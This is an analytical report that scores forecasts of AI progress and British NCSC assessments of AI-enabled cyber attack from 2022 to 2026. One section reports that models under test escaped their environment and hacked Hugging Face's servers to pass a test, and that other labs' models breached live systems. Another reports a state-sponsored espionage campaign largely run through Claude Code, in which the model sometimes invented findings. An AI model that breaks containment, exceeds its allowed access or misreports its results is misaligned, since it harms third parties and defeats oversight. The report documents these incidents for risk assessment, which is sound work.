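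Encryption's advantages largely disappear when an attack comes from new mathematics. In 2022 researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for the post-quantum standards, in about an hour on a single processor core. No trend had pointed to that result, and a somewhat longer key would not have been a satisfactory fix. AI may make such surprises more frequent. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. The agency wants the move to post-quantum standards to include cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that operators can replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. Operators can do this without predicting which algorithm will fail.

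## Forecasts of AI progress from 2022 to 2026, scored

Forecasters can measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, but they have no formula for predicting it like the one cryptographers have for how hard the next key will be to break. Since 2022, several groups have recorded predictions of benchmark scores, company revenue and social effects before anyone knew the results. These records are a fairer test than the technology-cost studies, which could include only products with long unbroken histories. Predicting no change was usually the worse forecast for benchmarks and revenue, often by a wide margin, but it has done well so far for AI's social effects.

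### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised, but it also included questions about the next few years. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on the tournament's questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. For four AI questions, it gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

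| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results were better than the forecasters expected. Better language models raised all the scores at once, so these were not four independent surprises. But forecasters had already had one warning. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes forecasts for MATH and MMLU that were commissioned before the tournament. In 2022, the true scores were far into the upper tail of those forecasts.

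A strict no-change forecast gives the Olympiad gold medal a probability of zero, so its Brier score is 1.00, the worst possible. The superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. The experts gave the medal such a low probability that they scored only a little better than the no-change forecast.

Over all 38 questions, however, individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The group's median forecast did better than most individuals. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly.

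The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. So a general habit of underestimating technology does not explain these forecasters' caution about AI.

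The tournament's organisers hoped short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but found almost no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about the extinction estimates.

### The 2025 survey as a test of both rules

A better comparison comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted where various measures would stand at the end of 2025. The respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter. According to the research group Epoch AI, half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was inclined to expect fast progress.

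Four of the questions were about benchmarks scored in per cent. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real software bugs to fix, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld has everyday computer tasks, and FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results but did not score a no-change forecast, which assumes that benchmark scores stay the same. Its figures are enough to calculate that forecast's error, and the last two columns give the errors of both forecasts in percentage points.

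| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Error, no change | Error, median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 25.9 | 7.1 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47.0 | 20.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 38.7 | 0.7 |
| Mean | | | | 39.9 | 10.1 |

The median forecast was more accurate than the no-change forecast on every benchmark, and the no-change forecast's average error was four times as large. A fifth measure, RE-Bench, tests AI systems on open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The starting score was about 0.6, the median forecast was 1.1, and the actual score was 1.13.

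The starting values make a forecast of no change look a little worse than it should. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, and reported 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. Using those two scores as baselines reduces the average error of the no-change forecast from 40 points to 30. The US government's AI Safety Institute had also measured 45% on Cybench with an earlier OpenAI model, but the organisers did not know this and told respondents that the record was 35%. Correcting that too brings the error to 28 points, still nearly three times that of the median forecast. However, o3 had five attempts at each SWE-Bench problem, while the survey counted only first attempts, so 71.7% is too high a starting value.

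FrontierMath shows how quickly a demonstrated level can go out of date. Anyone who relied on the record of 2% when the survey opened was wrong by a factor of 12 three weeks later, when o3 scored 24%. Among people who answered before o3, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was below 24%, so o3 passed it before 2025 began.

These forecasts came from human judgement, which mixes trends with hunches. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried mechanical extrapolation. They used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models and pick the better one. The rating *z* of the best models had risen in a nearly straight line with release date *t*, and a benchmark score *y* follows an S-shaped curve as the rating rises:

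*z* = *at* + *b*

*y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*cz* + *d*)))

The method's four constants come from past data. Pimpale and colleagues tested it and five other methods on 38 older models, each time hiding the later ones. Its typical error for the best models was about 10 percentage points, the second lowest of the six. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best systems would score 87% on SWE-Bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. Compared with the results at the end of 2025, the first forecast was 6 points too high and the second 16 points too low. Forecasts of no change from the records at the time, 62% and 45%, would have been 19 and 37 points too low.

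The formula therefore did about as well as the crowd. It did much worse on RE-Bench, where it predicted 0.73. Pimpale and colleagues had no RE-Bench scores from well-tuned systems to fit, and they warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering. Even so, 0.73 was closer to the result than 0.6.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained it, and the average across the five benchmarks was 81%. An official who had planned for the whole range instead of the midpoint would have been surprised about as often as the forecasters expected.

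### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

Respondents to the same survey also forecast the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, given a starting figure of $4.7 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, even though these forecasters expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of 6.5.

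Another stale baseline is part of the explanation, because the figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that total revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct baseline, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the answer, the worst result in the survey.

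Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By Epoch AI's count, all three ratings rose. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26 (lower is better), about what a 50% forecast on each question would score, while a forecast of no change scores 1.00. The rise in the weapons rating is debatable, because OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved.

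A forecast of no change in public concern was clearly more accurate than the median forecast. Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% had been naming computers or advancing technology. The median forecast was 2% by the end of 2025, and the result was about 0.625%. The no-change forecast was off by roughly 0.2 percentage points and the median forecast by almost 1.4.

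As with technology costs, a forecast of growth is more accurate than a forecast of no change whenever actual growth is more than half of what was predicted. Actual growth was 0.78 times the median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified, 1.02 times for FrontierMath, 1.35 for OSWorld, 1.74 for Cybench and 2.27 for revenue. For public concern, it was 0.11 to 0.15 times the forecast, depending on which months of polling are used for the starting value.

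### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). LEAP puts new questions every month to 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. It also surveys superforecasters and the general public.

In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 such problems. The top four models had each solved one when the panel answered, and GPT-5.2 solved five. With so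 few problems, luck alone could easily move a score by 12 points. The median forecast for 2026 was still at least 19 points too low, and a no-change forecast of one problem in 15 would have been at least 26 points too low.

The panel's forecast of the time horizon is more informative because it can be compared directly with the past trend. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR, which measures the horizon, put it at 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' median matches what the horizon would have reached on 31 December if it had doubled every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025 at the 50% success rate.

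On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the experts expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

The same experts gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. It would do so in September 2027 if the seven-month trend continued. The experts extrapolated for the rest of 2026 and then assumed a sharp slowdown. The superforecasters, who said 2028, assumed a milder one.

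In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored the panel's forecasts and several older ones. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has an interest in the result, but he also scored his own forecasts. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel. The best score had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

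According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. He suggests that when a company leader predicted something within six months, a better forecast would have been six to 18 months.

The largest error concerned research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Neither rule would have helped much. Assuming no change gives a probability of zero, and there was no trend to extrapolate because AI had never solved such a problem before. Scores on FrontierMath were the nearest substitute,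 and Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and finding new answers.

### Why forecasters were too slow

Todd says he made errors because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and, in early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster pace would last. Many of his forecasts therefore fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months on the old trend and every four on the new one. After a year, it would be 3.3 times its starting length on the old trend and 8 times on the new one, and a forecast halfway between them on a logarithmic scale would be 5.1 times. That forecast would be 36% too low if the faster trend held and 56% too high if progress fell back to the old pace.

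This was a reasonable way to hedge, similar to the damping that improved forecasts in the M-competitions, where most trends weakened over time. The pace of AI progress did not fall back, and damping made the forecasts worse. One such episode doesn't overturn the result from thousands of business series, but it shows that damping a trend can lead to a missed warning when progress accelerates.

His other mistake was to read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% in a year is a doubling, and an equal rise the next year would take a system from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who adds percentage points instead might expect it to reach only 12%. Scores cannot keep doubling all the way to 100%, so Pimpale and colleagues use an S-shaped curve, on which the logarithm of the odds, ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)), rises by the same amount each year.

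FrontierMath shows the size of the difference. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. The table extrapolates that year's progress for nine more months, to September 2026.

| Method | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 41% |
| Same number of percentage points a year | 70% |
| S-shaped curve, starting from 2% | 91% |
| S-shaped curve, starting from o3's 24% | 55% |
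| Actual score | 94% |

The curve from 2% comes very close to the actual score, but a forecaster who started from o3's score, only weeks later, would have been almost 40 points too low. Two data points are a poor basis for a trend, especially in a measure that jumps as much as this one. All three extrapolations were still more accurate than a forecast of no change.

Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had attached to their Cybench forecasts, which were the least accurate of the benchmark forecasts. Some respondents had argued that the tasks looked hard, without extrapolating from existing scores. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. They were wrong about what companies would disclose, and an official who relies on published results could make the opposite mistake by assuming that a company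 lacks a capability because it hasn't reported one.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts were too fast. The best known is AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project, finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. The median across the 15 individual predictions is 84%, but seven of them are about computing power. Todd, writing later in 2026, cites an estimate of 70–90%. All these figures are above 50%, so the scenario was still closer to events on average than a forecast of no progress.

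Extrapolation did worse than a forecast of no change on one benchmark. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The prediction was 10.5 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been 2.5 points too low. The starting value was probably too high, since it matches the score that o3 got with five attempts. Scores grow so little over a few months that a slightly wrong baseline can easily make an extrapolation less accurate than a forecast of no change.

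Members of the team behind AI 2027 also entered the AI Digest survey, and three of them placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they did especially well on Cybench and public concern. Each did worst on a benchmark where he had predicted more progress than occurred.

Some forecasts for FrontierMath were also too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%, which was 25 points above the result. Epoch AI's analyst had also expected the score to exceed 50% and thought 75% was a reasonable guess. The score reached 94% nine months later, so these forecasts were early by at most nine months. An error of that size matters little for a risk assessment that covers two or three years.

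Prominent people making bold public claims did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the most high-profile predictions, and only one of the five it has settled so far came true. The four failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters of 2022 had thought very unlikely.

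In another, older counter-example, 352 AI researchers estimated in 2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events six years later and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the pace "just right". The systematic underestimates seem to begin with the language models of the 2020s.

### Benchmarks and the rest of the world

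Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but a forecast of no change would have been right too. LEAP's experts forecast almost no change in hiring. In late 2025, people with at most a year's experience made up 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies, down from 15% in 2023, and the median expert expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panel members attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy.

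Even in software, where benchmark scores rose fastest, the benefits were harder to find. The AI Futures Project describes a randomised trial in which METR let experienced programmers use early-2025 AI tools on some tasks but not others, and the tasks took longer with AI. Epoch AI notes that benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and give quick feedback on whether an answer works, which is rarely true of real research projects.

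Revenue does not fit this pattern. It grew faster than even enthusiasts predicted. Because it measures how much people pay to use AI, it is probably more relevant than GDP or opinion polls to an assessor of misuse, who needs to know how soon people will take up a new capability. However, the behavior of paying customers is a poor guide to that of criminals. Adoption also exceeded the forecasts in LEAP, where most panel members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 and the figure was 5.7%.

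The choice of questions affects all of these scores. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current systems mostly fail, and AI companies then work to raise the scores, so a no-change forecast is bound to do badly. Once scores are near the maximum, as they were on FrontierMath by September 2026, a no-change forecast becomes excellent, but its accuracy is not evidence about capability. The 2022 tournament favored no-change forecasts because many of its questions were about events that were unlikely to happen in any three-year period.

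Many predictions never get a score. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Anthony Aguirre's claim that humanity has "about a year or two left" to decide whether to replace itself with machines, which no measurement could settle. Others can't be scored because the measure they relied on was discontinued. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people's beliefs, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025, so nobody can say whether that forecast was too high or too low.

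## British government assessments of AI and cyber attack, 2024 to 2026

Government threat assessments are often too vague to score, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, attaches a probability to most of its judgements. It published assessments of AI and cyber attack in January 2024, May 2025 and autumn 2026, each with a horizon of roughly two years. They cover what attackers will do as well as what AI systems can do, whereas most recorded AI forecasts are about benchmark scores.

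### The probability yardstick

British intelligence analysts express likelihood in seven set phrases, a scale called the PHIA probability yardstick. PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official who sets their standards.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
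| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

On this scale, an event that officials call "unlikely" has about a three in ten chance of happening, though many readers would ignore an event described that way. If the analysts are well calibrated, about that share of their "unlikely" events will happen, so a single one happening does not prove they made a mistake.

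The scale also allows a comparison between the NCSC's forecast and a strict no-change forecast of 0%. If "unlikely" means 30%, its Brier score is 0.49 when the event happens and 0.09 when it does not. The no-change forecast scores 1 and 0 respectively. For an event with a true probability *p*, the expected score is 0.09 + 0.4*p* for "unlikely" and *p* for no change, so "unlikely" has the lower, and therefore better, expected score whenever *p* is above 15%.

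### January 2024: better versions of existing techniques

Attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree when the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024. AI could write convincing phishing messages, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files, without the language mistakes that often give them away. It also helped attackers research targets and write code.

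The NCSC expected the threat through 2025 to come from improved versions of existing techniques. It judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, and would likely add to the threat from ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. Sophisticated uses were highly likely to remain confined to groups with good training data, money, and expertise in both AI and hacking.

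The assessment is inconsistent about how much AI will help amateurs. According to its text, any help with malware, finding software flaws and moving through a network will highly likely go only to groups that are already capable. But its table of expected uplift lists a "moderate uplift (from low base)" in malware and other attack tools for the least skilled attackers, and only a minimal uplift for organised criminals. A case Anthropic reported in August 2025 fits the table and contradicts the text, since a ransomware seller seemed unable to build working malware without Claude's help.

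The NCSC also stated its assumption that there would be "no significant breakthrough" in transformative AI during the period. It defined transformative AI as a system with a transformative impact on society, and gave the example of a hypothetical system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. It warned that a breakthrough could matter greatly for malware and for zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet.

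This assumption is much weaker than a forecast of no change. The NCSC expected models to improve and spread, and steady progress adds up quickly even without a breakthrough. If the AI time horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years.

An NCSC press release on the same day was worded less carefully about probability. It said AI was "expected" to heighten the global ransomware threat, whereas the assessment had said "likely", meaning a probability of 55–75%.

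### May 2025: full automation "unlikely to 2027"

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, uses the words "almost certainly" in five of its six key judgements. Several of these are hard to get wrong, such as the judgement that poor security will give attackers more opportunity to misuse AI.

The NCSC thought it unlikely that anyone would develop "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" by 2027. Of its judgements, this was the one that later events could most easily disprove. It wrote that skilled people would still need to be involved, but that they would automate parts of an attack. It judged it highly likely that by 2027 they would use AI to operate at larger scale and avoid detection, and that the most significant development would be AI-assisted vulnerability research, the search for flaws in software and ways to exploit them.

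In May 2025, a no-change forecast would have been that people would keep running each stage of an attack, with AI assisting at some stages. The trend was towards AI taking over more of them. The NCSC gave full automation a 25–35% chance, which put its forecast between no change and a continuation of the trend, but closer to no change. A damped trend would have implied roughly the same.

In the assessment, the NCSC dropped its assumption that there would be no breakthrough and warned, "Technical surprise is likely." The warning is useful to readers but almost impossible to score, because the NCSC did not say what would count as a surprise. It also did not define "advanced," and "to 2027" could mean the start or end of that year.

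### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Four months later, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. In November 2025, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and called it the first reported cyber espionage campaign that AI had largely carried out.

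Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, from researching the targets to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and built the software that directed the model. They stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it and to decide which data to take. Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, for instance claiming to have passwords that did not work. Anthropic saw this as an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

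Critics disputed how much the report showed. An article on Nspirement argues that Anthropic published too little for other organisations to work out whether the same campaign had hit them. It also calls the claims unsurprising, because many tasks in an intrusion resemble the programming that Claude Code does every day. It further objects that the attackers seem to have got more reliable work out of the model than ordinary users do. A critic quoted by Winsome Marketing asks why AI models should give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when everyone else struggles with them.

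That last complaint is based on a misreading of the figure. Anthropic was estimating Claude's share of the work, not how often the work succeeded, and a model can do most of the work in an operation that usually fails. The complaint about missing technical detail is stronger, since only Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do.

The dispute makes little difference to the NCSC's forecasting record. Anthropic reported that skilled people were still involved, as the agency had predicted in May. If the critics are right that the company exaggerated the AI's role, those people did even more of the work.

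The campaign is harder to reconcile with the January 2024 assessment, whose two-year forecast period had not ended. The NCSC had written that training AI on good data would remain crucial to using it effectively in cyber operations. This group used an AI product that anyone could buy and mostly standard hacking tools. A defender of the assessment could reply that the techniques were therefore unsophisticated and only the degree of automation was advanced. The group was also state-sponsored, as the NCSC had expected the most advanced users to be.

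### AI models that attacked real systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment. According to Allens' *AI models broke out of a testing environment* (2026), the models then hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help them pass the test. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI concluded that safety and security "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities", as quoted in Lewis Silkin's *Houdini meet AI agents* (2026), and said it was strengthening its containment and monitoring.

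By early August, Anthropic had also disclosed that its models breached real infrastructure during security tests, as Salivio (2026) reported in *AI models breach live systems in cybersecurity tests*. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports similar breaches by Google's and Meta's models, bringing the total to four companies in one summer. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that someone had left exposed.

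No person directed the Hugging Face intrusion, and it ran from the model's escape to another company's servers. Whether it was a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced" attack depends on the meaning of "advanced", which the NCSC did not define. The intrusion is good evidence that a model can carry out an attack alone, but little evidence that criminals or states can make one do so reliably against a target of their choice. Neither NCSC assessment covered this kind of event, because both were about people and groups who use AI to attack, and OpenAI did not intend to attack anyone.

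### Scoring the judgements

The table gives a verdict on the main judgements as of early December 2026.

| Judgement | Stated probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **January 2024, to 2025** | | |
| The threat comes from improved existing techniques | none given | Held |
| Advanced uses appear before 2025 | 25–35% | Held: no public case |
| Sophisticated uses stay with groups that have training data, money and expertise | 80–90% | Failed on training data |
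| Only capable groups get help with malware and intrusion | 80–90% | Failed, on one reported case |
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | 95–100% | Unclear |
| **May 2025, to 2027** | | |
| Vulnerability research is the most significant development | 80–90% | Held so far |
| Skilled attackers use AI automation for scale and evasion | 80–90% | Held for scale |
| Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks | 25–35% | Happened in tests, arguably; no public case from attackers |
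| More efficient intrusions make attacks more frequent and intense | 95–100% | Not visible yet |
| More states and other groups gain AI-enabled tools | 80–90% | Too early |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | 40–50% | Too early |

The judgement about vulnerability research has the clearest support. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November 2026 that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. A British government pilot that used AI to search government networks found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. But most of the visible activity so far has been by defenders.

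The two "almost certain" judgements about the volume of attacks are much harder to assess. The NCSC classed 89 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. The more serious "highly significant" category grew by 50% (Jarnecki, 2025, *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*). An official checking the forecast at that point would probably have called it correct. But in the year to August 2026, when AI systems were far more capable, the NCSC counted only 80 nationally significant incidents.

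Even that fall is doubtful. Horne said in April 2026 that the number of incidents was "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm'*. At the previous year's rate of 17 a month, the count would have passed 80 by the end of January. Either he was speaking loosely or the NCSC had changed what it counts. The judgement is also about AI's effect on attacks, which a yearly total would not show. AI could have increased the number of attacks while better defences or police action reduced it.

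### The assessment to 2028

In June 2026 the NCSC judged it likely that by 2028 attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical national infrastructure, such as power or water supply, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), published that autumn, also looks ahead to 2028. In its annual review on 3 November, the agency judged two developments highly likely by 2028, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*. Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations.

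The ransomware judgement is the easiest to check, since one well-documented attack would confirm it. It is also a bolder kind of claim than the agency made in 2024, because nobody had publicly reported such an attack on British infrastructure. However, the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), left the probability out of its headline, which said that the UK was facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

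Other parts of the review predict continuity. One chapter, the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), says that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but is highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and at larger scale. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He expected AI to find old weaknesses on a previously impossible scale rather than invent new kinds of attack.

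Officials had already given a similar warning in June, when the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they added. Five months later, Martin notes, software makers were releasing patches at record rates, but experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. The agencies were right about the speed of the technology, but it is too soon to know whether their warning about attacks was early or a false alarm.

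The NCSC has also given differing views on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, so AI-enabled attacks would likely grow. The annual review says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control the systems under attack. Both could be right if Chismon is describing the next year or two and the review a longer period, but an official deciding how much to spend next year would want to know which applies.

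### The notice of 1 December 2026

Less than a month after the annual review, the NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It did so because of a result from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Two OpenAI models had broken through a simulated company network in every run that finished, though the network had been built without any deliberate flaw.

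In the notice, the agency tells organisations that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now likely out of date, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) and FromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. This includes the agency's own assessment of May 2025, which was supposed to last until 2027, and an analysis written in December 2025, less than a year before the notice.

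The simulated network in the test was smaller than most company networks and had no security team to notice the intrusion and respond. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse. The NCSC wrote, as quoted by KBY Technologies, that the result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It still thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic official standards. Defenders would probably be able to detect such attacks.

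Neither "possible – perhaps likely" nor Horne's "real prospect" is on the yardstick, and the first phrase could mean anything from a few per cent to 75%. Officials were in a hurry to get organisations to act when they wrote both phrases, but nobody will be able to score them properly as forecasts in 2028.

The NCSC bases one forecast in the notice directly on a trend. Open-weight models have been trailing the best models by four to six months, so it expects them to reach comparable capability during 2027. For a model released in November 2026, that would mean between March and May 2027. Attackers could then remove the safeguards themselves. An assessor who accepts laboratory tests run without safeguards would already count the capability as demonstrated.

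### Where the misses came from

The assumption of no breakthrough does little to explain why the judgement about training data failed. The assumption held, since nothing resembling transformative AI as the NCSC defines it had appeared by January 2026. The judgement failed because an ordinary commercial coding tool had become good enough. An assessor who writes "barring a breakthrough" may believe that this covers the risk of rapid progress, but it doesn't cover ordinary improvement.

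Anchoring better explains that miss. In 2024 the best AI hacking tools seemed to need special training data, and the NCSC expected that to remain true for two years. The CIA made a similar mistake when it treated the uranium listed in old geological surveys as a limit on the Soviet bomb. The NCSC did see a realistic possibility, meaning a 40–50% chance, that data and expertise would matter less over time as better models spread. That is hard to reconcile with the 80–90% chance it gave that sophisticated uses would stay with well-resourced groups.

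The NCSC did not anchor its forecast on full automation to current capabilities, which would have put the probability near zero. If the Hugging Face intrusion counts, the NCSC scored 0.49 against 1 for the no-change forecast, where lower is better. If only a deliberate attack counts and none comes to light, it scores 0.09 against 0. The agency's hedge therefore worsens its score by 0.09 if it was unnecessary and improves it by 0.51 if it was needed.

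The NCSC's other errors were in predicting how AI's capabilities would affect actual attacks. It was too cautious about what AI would be able to do, but probably too confident that attacks would visibly increase as a result. One likely reason is that attackers had little need for new methods. According to Constantin, most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen passwords and deception. Another is that victims cannot always tell when AI is involved, because a login with a stolen password may look the same whether a person or a model entered it. The totals may already include some of the increase without anyone having recognised it.

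A British official who counted only demonstrated capabilities in January 2024 would have described the typical attack of the next two and a half years fairly well, but would have missed the espionage campaign and the test models that broke into real companies. The practical advice would have been much the same either way, since the NCSC says the measures it recommended in December 2026 are not new. But it now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and an organisation that has never patched that quickly will probably need more than a few weeks to learn how.

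## Measured growth in AI cyber capability, and the harm observed so far

The AI Security Institute (AISI), whose test prompted the NCSC's notice of 1 December 2026, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so its earlier results can be used to check both forecasting rules on cyber capability. Security firms have counted the software flaws that attackers exploit, and at least until the middle of 2026, that count grew far more slowly than AI cyber capability.

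### How AISI measures a cyber time horizon

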